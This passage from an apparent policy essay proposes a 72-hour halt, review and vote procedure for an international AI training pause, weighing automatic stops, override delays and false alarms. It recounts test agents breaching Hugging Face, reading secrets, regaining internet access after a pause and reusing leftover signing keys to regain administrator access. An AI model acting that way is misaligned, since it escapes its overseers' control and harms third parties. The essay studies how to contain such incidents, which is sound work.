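- By hour 24. Reviewers whom the declaring body draws by lot, none from the accusing or accused state, get access to the logs and staff.
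- By hour 60. The reviewers report on whether the event happened, whether it is continuing, and whether the system could do harm if it restarted. The accused party replies.
- Hour 72. The declaring body votes. Unless a majority confirms the halt, it lapses. If a majority does, the halt lasts another 14 days, and an extension requires new evidence.

Reviewers could not explain in three days why a system had misbehaved. METR thinks narrower initial investigations could give outsiders the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder. A thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run the models. That work could continue during the 14 days.

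Reviewers should also have their own AI tools ready. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. The company then ran an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

The clause would have helped in a real loss of control, but less than one might hope. An effective pause at 12:33 on 19 July, half an hour after the alert, would have come more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The same rule might have stopped the tests on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, because staff could not have dismissed that alert as false.

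But OpenAI did interrupt the tests in early July, after agents had crashed the software store. It blocked the weakness it had found and resumed on 7 July. The next day, the agents got back on the internet by another route. The pause was not enough because nobody had understood the agents' message board well enough to know what needed fixing. The vote at hour 72 should therefore depend on whether the cause is under control, not just on whether a fault has been repaired. Reviewers would also need logs that the agents could not alter.

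A state under a pause could have used the same attack as a pretext, blaming a rival and asking to resume training in self-defence. On 16 July the damage was real and Hugging Face could not name the attacker. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis" (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). If the state's crisis clause allowed overrides on unconfirmed warnings, it could have been training for four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

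Under the two-stage clause, the state could have obtained at most a halt to the rival's suspicious runs. The reviewers would have found nothing connecting those runs to the attack, and the halt would have lapsed on 19 July, a day before the truth came out. The reviewers wouldn't have needed to know who was guilty, because the accuser would have had to prove its case. The same burden of proof would sometimes end the halt for a guilty party because the evidence took more than three days to find, but inspectors could keep watching that party afterwards.

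### Quick to stop, slow to override

The timetable deliberately lets one official halt a training run within an hour but makes an override wait for attribution and a vote. This is because a mistaken halt delays a developer by about three days, while a mistaken override results in a powerful model that still exists afterward.

An enforcer could still use quick halts to hold back a rival. A 72-hour halt every week would take away 43% of the rival's training time, even if reviewers rejected every alert. The settlement could allow each party only two unconfirmed halts a year, which would limit the rival's loss to six days a year from each accuser. It could also make an accusing state pause its own largest training run for as long as the halt lasts. That would remove most of the advantage for a leading developer, but an accuser with no large run would have nothing to lose. The duty officer should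 not work for the enforcer, and a halt should cover named runs rather than a whole country's industry.

A party that had used both of its permitted halts and then saw a real danger would have to persuade another member to raise the alert. Halts that reviewers later confirm should therefore not count towards the limit.

Slow overrides are dangerous if someone outside the settlement advances quickly. Suppose the members take 30 days to approve an override and another 30 to train a defensive model. If the outsider's capabilities doubled every four months, they would grow by a factor of about 1.4 in those 60 days, and the members could probably make up the difference by training a somewhat larger model. If they doubled every week, they would grow by a factor of about 380.

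Approving the override faster would not protect the members from an outsider that improves very fast. Even if they approved it in three days, the outsider would improve 26-fold before the defensive model was ready, because training alone takes 30 days. A quick override would also bring back most of the risk of false claims.

The members could instead train a defensive model in advance, under an ordinary exception to the pause, and keep it in joint custody. In an emergency they would vote only on whether to use it, for a fixed time and under supervision. They could vote within days because the model would already be trained and they could lock it up again afterwards. But the model would be a target for theft, and it would become outdated. After a year of doubling every four months, an outsider's best model could be about eight times ahead of a defensive model that had matched it at the start.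 The members would have to keep updating theirs, which would weaken the pause. If a rival depends on imported chips, cutting off its supply early may be safer.

### Whether people can respond fast enough

A more basic objection is that no procedure that involves people can keep up with AI. OpenAI's agents needed 13 hours to take over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and a future system might need minutes. By the time reviewers reached a data centre, the system could have copied itself elsewhere.

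The first step can be automatic, though. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test if staff did not answer an alert. It also claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and a company can easily design a monitor that catches an attack it has already studied. But it seems sound to have machines stop a run and people decide whether to restart it, and this would leave people the three days they need.

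But an automatic stop has to work. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded, and found no stop in about 80% of them. For AI agents, the main thing missing was the technical ability to stop the system. He also warns that stopping an agent in one place may leave it running in another. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software store, and used them to regain administrator access. Developers would have to build and test ways of stopping their systems before an emergency, and inspectors could require them to demonstrate a complete stop once or twice a year.

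Systems that automatically stop AI models also raise false alarms, and a hostile party could trigger them on purpose. A short pause in training is tolerable, but stopping a model that hospitals or power grids depend on would be much worse. The automatic stop should therefore apply to training and testing, and people should decide whether to stop systems in public use.

With these precautions, a 72-hour review looks fast enough for AI progress at the rates of 2026. It would remain fast enough by the 10% standard until the doubling time fell below about 22 days. If progress were faster, a halt could still hold the members' own systems while people caught up, but the clause would not slow a developer outside the settlement. The members would have to stop such a developer from getting enough chips months before there was an emergency to declare.
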